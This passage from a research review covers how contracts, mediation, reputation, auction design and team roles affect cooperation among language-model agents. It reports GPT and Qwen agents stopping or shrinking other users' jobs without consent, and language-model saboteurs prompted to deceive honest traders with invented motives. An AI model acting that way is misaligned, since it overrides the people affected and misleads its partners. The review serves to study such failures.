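Payoffs were lower with the fuller record in all four dilemmas, even though it should help in theory because it lets players distinguish exploitation from punishment. Tewolde suggests that the extra information became clutter. Each line of the record leads to the partner's earlier matches, then to those partners' matches, and the agent has to work out from all of these who was at fault.

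The evidence that a fuller record does harm is fairly weak, though. Most of the difference in the average comes from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues also varied the length of the record and the chance of another round. Results were worse with the fuller record in three of the five settings and better in two.

The length of the record had a clearer effect. With both kinds of reputation, payoffs were higher when the record covered two rounds than three or four. They were also higher when the chance of another round was 70% than when it was 80%, although a lower chance gives players less reason to protect their reputation. Models that calculated the value of a good reputation would not respond this way. Under repetition, neither setting mattered much, which is compatible with the theory because every probability tested was above the threshold of 1/2.

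### Selection among the models

The averages above assume that all six models are equally common. If users switch to models that earn more, the mix will change. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more than average grow as a share of the population. At each of 1,000 steps, they multiplied each model's share by e^(0.1 × payoff) and rescaled the shares to add up to 1.

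Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, and the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02. The average payoff rose to 0.99 under repetition and to almost exactly 1 under mediation and under contracts. This test could not be run for reputation, because reputation matches mix many models. The models did not learn during the simulation. The payoff rose because agents that refuse to delegate or break off cooperation earn less under these mechanisms, so their share shrinks, and the remaining models cooperate with each other almost every time.

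This makes the mechanisms look more robust than the averages do, but only against the six models in the test. Replicator dynamics cannot introduce a new strategy, so the simulation doesn't show what would happen if a developer built a model to exploit the others. The outcome also depends on the starting mixture. A population of only constant defectors would not change, since universal defection is still an equilibrium.

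### How good were the agents' own proposals?

In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games, mainly because GPT-4o and, depending on the game, Qwen3-30B or GPT-5.2 designed poor mediators.

Cooperation was weakly dominant under 94% of the contracts proposed for the public goods game and 81% of those for the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, the success rate was 83% for Claude and 50% to 67% for the other models. Trust game contracts need much larger payments because the second player can earn 20 instead of 10 by keeping the investor's money. A charge for defecting must therefore be at least 10, compared with just over 1 in the prisoner's dilemma.

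A group can adopt a good mechanism even if some members design badly. If two agents each have an independent 80% chance of proposing a good contract, at least one proposal is good 96% of the time, and the vote can select it. In most combinations of game and mechanism, 70% to 90% of votes had at least one proposal that every agent approved. The high scores for contracts and mediation are therefore partly due to the voting procedure, so Tewolde says the ranking applies to these implementations and not to whole families of mechanisms.

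### A marketplace with cheats

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, July 2026) shows how much the implementation matters in a simulated marketplace where 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents bartered for 200 rounds. Each agent could produce one of three goods. It lost 1 point for each unit it produced and earned 3 points for each unit it consumed of the other two goods. An agent that received a trade proposal could accept, refuse, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Ng and Shen told each agent in its prompt that it had no obligation to cooperate and should maximise its own total.

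The researchers added programs that always cheated, for a total of four from round 51, eight from round 101 and sixteen from round 151. The table shows the original agents' average points.

| Condition | Rounds 1–50, no cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop and add trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator that fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
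| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation score | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Mediation did well again, but contracts did worse than no mechanism at all. CoopEval's baseline was a one-shot game, whereas agents in the messages-only market traded repeatedly with the same seven to nine neighbours and kept a record of who had cheated them. They therefore already had repetition and a private form of reputation. They earned about six points a round that way, so a further mechanism could improve on this only if its benefits outweighed the trouble of using it.

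Contracts were hard to use in the marketplace. In CoopEval, the agents voted once on a contract and then played, but in the marketplace they had to propose, review and sign a separate contract for each deal. Of 4,817 contracts, agents rejected 723 and let 725 expire, and they broke 708 of the 3,330 that came due. By contrast, delegating a trade to the mediator took a single action and cost nothing.

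The penalty may also have been too small. An agent that broke a contract lost 6 points to the victim, the value of two consumed units, apparently regardless of the deal's size. An agent that keeps three units it had promised and trades them for three units it needs gains up to 9 points. Ng and Shen do not report whether agents broke contracts for this reason or because they had run out of goods.

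The number of trades can't be the main factor, although the paper's explanation emphasizes it. Trades fell by 78%, from 12,563 with messages only to 2,717 with contracts, but points fell by only 7%. Mediation had 34% fewer trades than the messages-only market and 29% more points.

The reputation score also falls too slowly when a program cheats. Everyone starts at 1.0, and each trade moves the score a tenth of the way towards 1 or 0. If this applied to the newcomers, a program that cheated in its first six trades would still have a score of 0.53.

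Ng and Shen then replaced the simple cheats with language-model agents and improved their prompts over six versions. In the most damaging version, the cheating agents cited real trades and added uncheckable claims about motives, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. They also flooded other agents with tempting proposals. This lowered the honest agents' total under mediation by 13%, to 1,350, but the market kept working, and Ng and Shen conclude that mediation can be "bent but not broken". They did not run the same attack on the other mechanisms, so it is unclear whether mediation resists it better than the others do.

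Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences are unreliable. With the first version of the saboteurs' prompt, the honest agents' total rose by 14%, almost as much as mediation's lead over the second-best mechanism. Ng and Shen attribute the rise to the extra goods the saboteurs brought to the market, but it could be chance.

### What a contract cannot observe

Ng and Shen cite a theorem showing that even well-designed contracts have a limit, from *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts from the economic theory of incomplete contracts, in which a contract can depend only on what someone can observe and prove. If two situations look the same to the person enforcing the contract, it must treat them alike, even when the best action differs between them. Huang and colleagues prove that, on average, the best result selfish players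 can then reach in equilibrium is strictly worse than the best possible one.

The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the main assumption, which is that, with some positive probability, a situation arises in which none of the best outcomes is an equilibrium under the mechanism. The average loss must then be positive. Huang and colleagues give two cases in which the assumption holds, one where a player can defect without leaving any evidence and one where the gain from defecting is larger than the biggest penalty the contract can impose. They accept that it fails if contracts can cover everything or if penalties are unlimited. In the first version of the abstract, they wrote that no "realistic" mechanism could remove the loss, but the abstract on the conference's website has "common" in place of "realistic".

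In their main example, two agents agree to work together under a contract that can check whether each takes part but not how hard it works. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above, their formula gives the row player these payoffs once the contract forces both to cooperate.

| | Other works hard | Other slacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Work hard** | 1.83 | 1.58 |
| **Slack** | 2.00 | 1.50 |

Each agent does better by slacking if the other works hard, and by working hard if the other slacks. So in the pure-strategy equilibria, one agent works hard and the other slacks. Their total is 3.58, 2% below the 3.67 they would get if both worked hard. The loss is larger if they can't agree on who works hard. Two copies of the same model would each have to work hard a third of the time, and would average 1.67 each, 9% less than in the best outcome.

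### Selfish, default and prosocial agents

Huang and colleagues tested this game on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and Grok 4.1 Fast. The models received instructions to maximise their own payoff, instructions to maximise the group's total, or neither. They played without a contract, with an agreement that nobody enforced, or with a contract that a program enforced. The table shows how often both agents cooperated and worked hard in the version based on the prisoner's dilemma.

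| Instructions | No contract | Unenforced agreement | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own payoff | 0% | 10% | 39% |
| Neither | 9% | 89% | 87% |
| Maximise the total | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Huang and colleagues interpret the gap of about 60 percentage points in the last column as confirming the theorem. When effort was not hidden, the gap was only 16 points and could have been due to chance. But this measure counts only games that reached the best possible outcome, so it exaggerates the loss. Selfish agents with an enforced contract earned 63% as much as prosocial agents without one. This 37% shortfall is still far larger than the theorem requires, so most of it probably comes from how the agents bargained and played.

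The middle row weakens the case for special prosocial training. Agents with no instructions about whose payoff to maximise reached the best outcome nearly nine times out of ten after making an agreement, even an unenforceable one. The bottom row is close to what the instructions alone should produce, since the best outcome is defined as the one with the highest total payoff.

They also ran a fishing game in which five agents shared a pond of 100 fish. The remaining fish doubled each month, up to 100, so the agents could together take 50 a month, or 600 a year, without depleting the stock. Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 fish, and unenforced agreements raised it by about 30. Enforced contracts did not raise it, and they lowered it by 28 when growth was predictable.

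In the predictable version, a perfect contract only had to limit each agent to ten fish, but the agents set limits that were too low. With a limit of six, for example, they would take 30 fish and leave 70, even though 50 were enough to double back to the pond's maximum of 100. They rarely corrected these mistakes, renegotiating in only 12% of the rounds in which the contract was clearly inefficient. They fell short because of their limited reasoning, not because the contract depended on something that couldn't be observed.

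In an older objection to the theory, cited by Huang and colleagues, the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argue that parties who can predict their possible payoffs and commit not to renegotiate can write a contract in terms of those payoffs instead of describing every situation. Other economists doubt that people can meet these conditions. Software agents might find the commitment easier, because a program can enforce a contract that nobody can change. In the hidden-effort game, the final payoffs reveal who slacked, so a contract that could depend on them would solve the problem, but the experiment's contracts had no access to them.

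### Can a platform rely on prosocial agents?

Prosocial agents can do better than selfish ones when a contract can't cover what matters because it can't be observed. Huang and colleagues model prosocial agents as maximising their own payoff plus λ times the group's total. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the total by 1, so an agent cooperates only if λ is above 1. Working hard when the other player does lowers the player's own payoff by 1/6 and raises the total by only 1/12, so it requires λ above 2. When Huang and colleagues estimated λ from the play of five models without special instructions, it was at or near zero for four of them and at least 4.1 for GPT-4o.

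Tewolde and colleagues object that prosocial training or prompting works only if developers and users choose to do it. The operator of an open platform can't assume that they all will, and those who opt out gain an advantage. In a population of cooperators and defectors who meet at random in the one-shot dilemma, defectors always earn 1 point more than cooperators. Under the replicator rule above, a population with 99 cooperators for every defector would be evenly split after about 46 steps. If every pair had to play under the contract with a payment of 2, cooperators would earn 1 point more than defectors, and the defectors would decline at the same rate.

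Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can cause a prosocial group to collapse. They suggest that agents might inspect each other's code for prosociality before working together. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, write that "aligned individuals are not enough" and emphasise the rules instead.

If signing is voluntary, a prosocial partner can remove a selfish agent's reason to sign a contract. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish agent signs because it expects mutual defection, with a payoff of 1, if it refuses. But an agent that maximises the total payoff will cooperate even without a contract, since its partner's gain outweighs its own loss. The selfish agent can then refuse to sign, defect and earn 3. To prevent this, the platform would have to make the contract compulsory, or the prosocial agent would have to refuse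 to cooperate with anyone who hasn't signed, even when that lowers the total payoff.

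## Designing information, roles and simple choices

Contracts and mediators change the payoff from each action. An operator can also keep the payoffs fixed and change how agents choose, what they see, who is responsible for what, and how many agents there are.

### An auction that needs less reasoning

With a single item for sale, the VCG mechanism discussed earlier is a sealed-bid second-price auction. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding exactly what the item is worth to the bidder is a dominant strategy. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises in small steps, and the remaining bidders decide at each step whether to stay or leave. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which the final rival dropped out. The dominant strategy is to stay until the price reaches the item's value to the bidder. If everyone follows these strategies, both auctions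 give the item to the same bidder at about the same price.

People play the dominant strategy more often in the clock auction. The economist Shengwu Li explained this in 2017 with the concept of obvious strategy-proofness. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at every point where a player could depart from it, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every player has such a strategy.

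Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, gives the example of a bidder who values an item at $3.50. Bids are whole dollars from $0 to $7, and a tie means no sale. The dominant bid is $4. Bidding $7 instead changes the result only if the highest rival bid is $4, $5 or $6, and in each case the bidder pays more than the item is worth. The bidder has to go through these cases to see that $4 is better. Comparing the worst result of bidding $4 (winning nothing) with the best result of bidding $7 (getting the item for free) does not show this.

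Suppose the price in the clock auction has reached $2. Leaving now earns nothing, and staying until $3.50 can't lose money. Above $3.50, leaving still earns nothing and staying can't make a profit. The bidder therefore never has to consider what rivals might do. Li (2024) draws the same distinction in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, explaining that optimal play requires a case-by-case comparison in the second-price auction but not in the ascending one.

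Obvious strategy-proofness does not account for limits on computation. If White has a winning strategy in chess, that strategy is obviously dominant because its worst result is a win, but this does not make it easy to find.

Zhang suggests another reason for the clock's success. Bids of $3 and $4 give different results only if the highest rival bid is exactly $3, so comparing neighbouring bids means considering only one case. Bidders in a clock auction make this comparison at every step. In a 2022 experiment by Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch, people submitted a sealed bid and then watched a clock play it out. This version is not obviously strategy-proof, but it removed about half of the difference in errors between the sealed-bid auction and a clock auction in which bidders see their rivals leave. Seeing rivals leave accounted for almost 40% of the difference. Choosing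 step by step, which makes the clock obviously strategy-proof, accounted for only 12%, which was not statistically significant.

### Language models as bidders

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) ran both auctions with four older models. In each auction, three bidders competed for an item worth between $0 and $49 to each of them. The clock did not show when rivals left. The table gives the average difference between bid and value.

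| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

The clock auction brought every average error closer to zero, and errors of $10 to $20 largely disappeared. A clock auction can hide overbidding because it ends without revealing how high the winner would have bid. But these models mostly bid too low, unlike people, who tend to bid too high.

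Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, compared models with human results that they reconstructed from published averages. GPT-4o's average error, as a percentage of the average correct bid, was 10.7% in sealed-bid auctions, 0.8% in clock auctions that showed when rivals dropped out, and 0.5% in clock auctions that hid this. The human figures were 9.3%, 3.5% and 5.8%, respectively. Seeing rivals drop out therefore seems to have helped people but not GPT-4o.

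The reasoning model GPT-5-mini had an error of only 1.4% with sealed bids, but in the clock auctions it stated the dominant strategy and never completed the step-by-step procedure, so the software recorded no bids. Zhu and colleagues also found that more capable models already bid close to their values, so a simpler auction can improve their bids only a little.

An operator who can't change an auction's rules can still change how they are described. Zhu and colleagues reduced the average size of the error in sealed bids from $3.20 to $1.29 by describing what happens if the bidder wins and if it loses. Explaining that the bid determines whether the bidder wins, but not the price it pays, reduced the error to $1.95. Neither improvement is quite significant after a correction for all 20 prompts they tested. In a task where students rank schools, explaining that a rejection only moves the student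 on to the next choice reduced ranking errors from 4.2% to 0.2%.

More reasoning did not always help. Asking bidders to think about what their rivals would do raised the average error from $3.16 to $3.93. Asking them to consider the worst case raised the share of written plans that mentioned it from 2% to 43%, but hardly changed their bids. The worst result is to win nothing, whether one bids too low or bids one's value, so thinking about the worst case can't correct underbidding.

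The most common plan was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense if winners pay their own bids. This strategy appeared in 66% of GPT-4o's plans under that rule and 68% under the second-price rule, so the model seems to have followed a general auction habit instead of working out what the rule implied. Shah and colleagues tried describing the sealed bid as an automatic exit price on an imaginary clock. GPT-4o's error fell from 11.8% to 6.2%, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 5.0% to 9.3%. An operator therefore has to test a description on the models that will use it.

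### What agents are shown

Information can also help copies of a model that need to make different choices. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete eight jobs only if at least six agents requested resource A and at least two requested B. In one condition, all nine agents saw the same random number, and in another, each saw a different one. The numbers did not affect the payoffs. With different numbers, requests for A hardly changed (158 out of 216, compared with 160), but agents in the same group now made different choices, and nine of the 24 groups completed all eight jobs. If each agent had requested A independently at that rate and none had waited, about 13 groups would have succeeded.

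A designer can also automate the search for helpful information. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) used one AI agent to redesign the conditions under which another model works. The inner model, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes a program that controls all the agents in a game, gets feedback on the program's performance, and revises it. The outer agent, Claude Opus 4.6, edits the inner model's prompt, its feedback, the helper functions its programs can use, and the number of revisions. It keeps a change only if the resulting program scores higher in test games. It can't alter the game, the scoring or the inner model's weights.

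The agents played two games of 1,000 steps each. In Cleanup, ten agents earn 1 point for each apple they collect, but apples grow only while a river is clean enough, and an agent loses 1 point each time it uses the cleaning beam. In Gathering, four agents share apples that regrow on a timer and can temporarily remove one another from the game.

Gallego measured welfare in two ways. Efficiency is the total points all agents earn per step, and maximin is the points the worst-off agent earns in the whole game. The table shows average results in Cleanup. The prompt search is an existing method that rewrites only the prompt and uses about the same number of test games.

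| Search and goal | Gemini, efficiency | Gemini, worst-off agent | Sonnet, efficiency | Sonnet, worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting design) | 1.93 | −159 | 0.86 | −151 |
| Prompt only, efficiency | 1.34 | −149 | 1.04 | −164 |
| Prompt only, maximin | 1.76 | 143 | −0.63 | −147 |
| Full search, efficiency | 3.20 | −211 | 3.12 | −196 |
| Full search, maximin | 3.16 | 290 | 2.57 | 179 |

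In Gathering, the full search raised efficiency from 2.04 to 2.49 with Gemini and from 0.03 to 2.52 with Sonnet. The agents' scores were nearly equal even though the search optimized only for efficiency.

An efficiency of 3.20 in Cleanup means that the ten agents earned 320 points each on average, yet the worst-off agent lost 211. The programs behind this result made some agents clean all the time. The outer agent added a way to share the cleaning in all four runs where the goal was maximin and in none of the four where it was efficiency. In three of the maximin runs it chose a rota, in which an agent's number and the current step determine whether it is that agent's turn to clean. Sharing the work reduced efficiency by 1% with Gemini and 18% with Sonnet, compared with the efficiency runs.

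More guidance could also make the programs worse. The outer agent discarded 46 changes because they did not raise the score. Half of these followed a few patterns, such as giving the inner model too many strategic hints or so much feedback on individual agents that it overcorrected.

As Gallego points out, one program controls every agent, so the result is not an equilibrium among selfish players. If each agent had its own owner, an agent could skip its turn to clean and still collect apples. The experiment shows that better information can help a limited programmer find a good joint plan. Separate owners would still need a reason to follow the plan, such as a contract or the prospect of future cooperation.

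### Responsibility in a team

Agents that share a goal can still each leave a problem for the others to solve. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it in bystanders to emergencies. Suppose an agent working alone checks the finished product 90% of the time, but each of nine agents in a team checks it only 10% of the time. If they decide independently, nobody checks in 0.9⁹ ≈ 39% of the team's projects, compared with 10% of the single agent's.

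*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which of 100 patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Twenty-eight patients had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to meet the safety goal, which meant an average cost of at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to favour.

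With Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, where a news recommender had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither a model's general capability nor its result on one task predicted how its team would do on the other.

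The table shows how much each change raised the safety score above the ordinary team's, in percentage points, with all five models combined. The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, who was responsible for the whole system's safety and was allowed to edit any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work.

| Change | Sepsis | Recommender |
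|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The gain from group chat in the sepsis task was not statistically significant and came mostly from Mythos Preview. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either.

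To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished system, noticed harm and tried to fix it. In the sepsis task, these behaviours accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage and 76% of the safety lead's, but only 6% of the document's. The document seems to have made agents more cautious without making them check more.

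These percentages are weaker evidence than the gains because the researchers assigned the team designs at random, but not the behaviours. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's final score, although its instructions required a quotation for every behaviour it recorded. In the recommender task, the behaviours accounted for only 16% of the single agent's advantage, and a safety lead alone made almost no difference. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation for the sepsis result but leaves most of the recommender gap unexplained.

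Raising the safety score also worsened the cost score. A program that treated every patient would get the best possible score on safety and the worst possible score on cost. The interventions mainly restored the single agent's priorities, which is an improvement only if one agrees with those priorities.

### Why a chief executive did not help

Anthropic found that roles made little difference when it had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. One prompt told the agents to form teams. Another prescribed teams for jobs such as programming, artistic direction and play-testing, and a third made one agent a chief executive who assigned work to the others. All three prompts led to bad games that did not run at human speed and had incomprehensible interfaces.

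The choice of model affected coordination more clearly. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but both groups merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while also working on each other's files.

These results conflict less with the safety lead's success than they seem to. The ordinary team in the sepsis task already had a manager who assigned work, and it still neglected safety. Anthropic's specialist teams divided the work further, and the chief executive's stated role was to assign it. In both studies, having someone assign work was not enough. The safety lead's job, by contrast, was to test the whole system against a stated goal and fix whatever was wrong.

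A lead also can't restore an ability that no agent has. A single Claude agent could write a sepsis program with a high safety score, but Anthropic concludes that current models have poor taste in games, and giving an agent a title cannot fix that. The published figures average the merging results over the three prompts, so they may not show modest effects. A closer comparison would have one agent play the game at human speed, with the authority to change any file, and would include a single agent building the game alone.

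### One agent for everyone or one each

The agents in these teams worked for the same user. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied users with different goals who share a resource. They compared a coordinator, one agent that serves everyone, with a team in which each user has a separate agent. There were 77 scenarios in four settings:

- Between 4 and 16 researchers share a computing budget for overnight jobs.
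- Four programmers want their fixes merged before a software release.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a full clinic, which has to move routine patients to make room.
- Groups of 4 to 16 people arrange a shared order or booking through personal assistants.

The table shows results as a percentage of the best possible outcome, with Claude Opus 5 first and Claude Sonnet 5 second. Agents in the teams could exchange messages.

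| Setting | Coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 / 32 | 30 / 12 |
| Software release | 92 / 93 | 81 / 78 |
| Clinic | 84 / 74 | 71 / 65 |

In the fourth setting, the researchers measured whether the final order or booking respected one user's specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the teams did.

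The reasons differed between settings. In the computing task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16, which looks like diffusion of responsibility. Adding a lead agent improved the Claude teams' results at every group size, even when the lead could only give advice. Teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator when the lead had instructions to rank jobs by value.

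A lead did not help the personal assistants, because their problem was timing. In at least 94% of cases, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request or already represented the user who made it. But the request was in that agent's context when it ordered in only 47% to 67% of cases. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 episodes without changes, the agents respected the request 46% of the time. Letting only a lead place the order gave 47%, while blocking the order until the agent had read its messages gave 73%.

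At the clinic, agents often offered urgent patients a later appointment or other advice. When the Opus 5 team was instructed to book these patients the same day and to act on information from other callers, its success rose from 71% to 95%. This is above the coordinator's 84%, but the coordinator apparently did not have the same instructions. Still, the teams' disadvantage seems to come largely from missing rules that an operator can supply.

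### What a single agent costs

A coordinator sees every user's request and decides which to sacrifice. The score for the computing task measures the total value of completed jobs, so a coordinator can score well while giving some users nothing. The score can also reward agents for overriding other users. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, and episodes where this happened usually scored higher than others in the same scenario. Opus 5 agents never interfered this way. If the users were competing sellers, a shared agent could fix prices without a private channel.

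Using one agent also means relying on one judgment. If the errors of n equally accurate agents have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the agents' effective sample size is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Ten agents are equivalent to about five independent ones when the correlation is 0.1, but to fewer than two when it is 0.5. Replacing ten copies of a model with one agent may therefore lose little, while replacing ten different models could lose much more.

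Copies of the same model can find different things if they search separately. Anthropic had 45 Mythos Preview agents look for security flaws in 15 software projects while sharing a forum, and they found 266. Agents that worked alone on assigned parts of the code found 21, using about a quarter as many tokens. The coordinated group missed nine of those 21. About half of the group's own discoveries were outside the assigned parts, so the totals do not show that coordination made the search more efficient.

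An operator can get much of the benefit of a coordinator by setting one order of priority for everyone and leaving each user with a separate agent. In the computing task, the leads only gave advice and had no power over anyone's jobs. In the software task, a team with a lead and a known order of priority reached 97% of the best result, and Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a lead. Someone still has to set the order, but users can more easily see and object to a published order than to a coordinator's private weighing of their requests. A lead whom everyone follows would also have the kind of concentrated influence that a price on attention reduces.

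These remedies need an operator, but Paliskara and colleagues warn that agents may also meet in shared spaces where nobody has appointed a lead or written any rules. For such cases, they suggest training agents to consider the welfare of other agents and their users.
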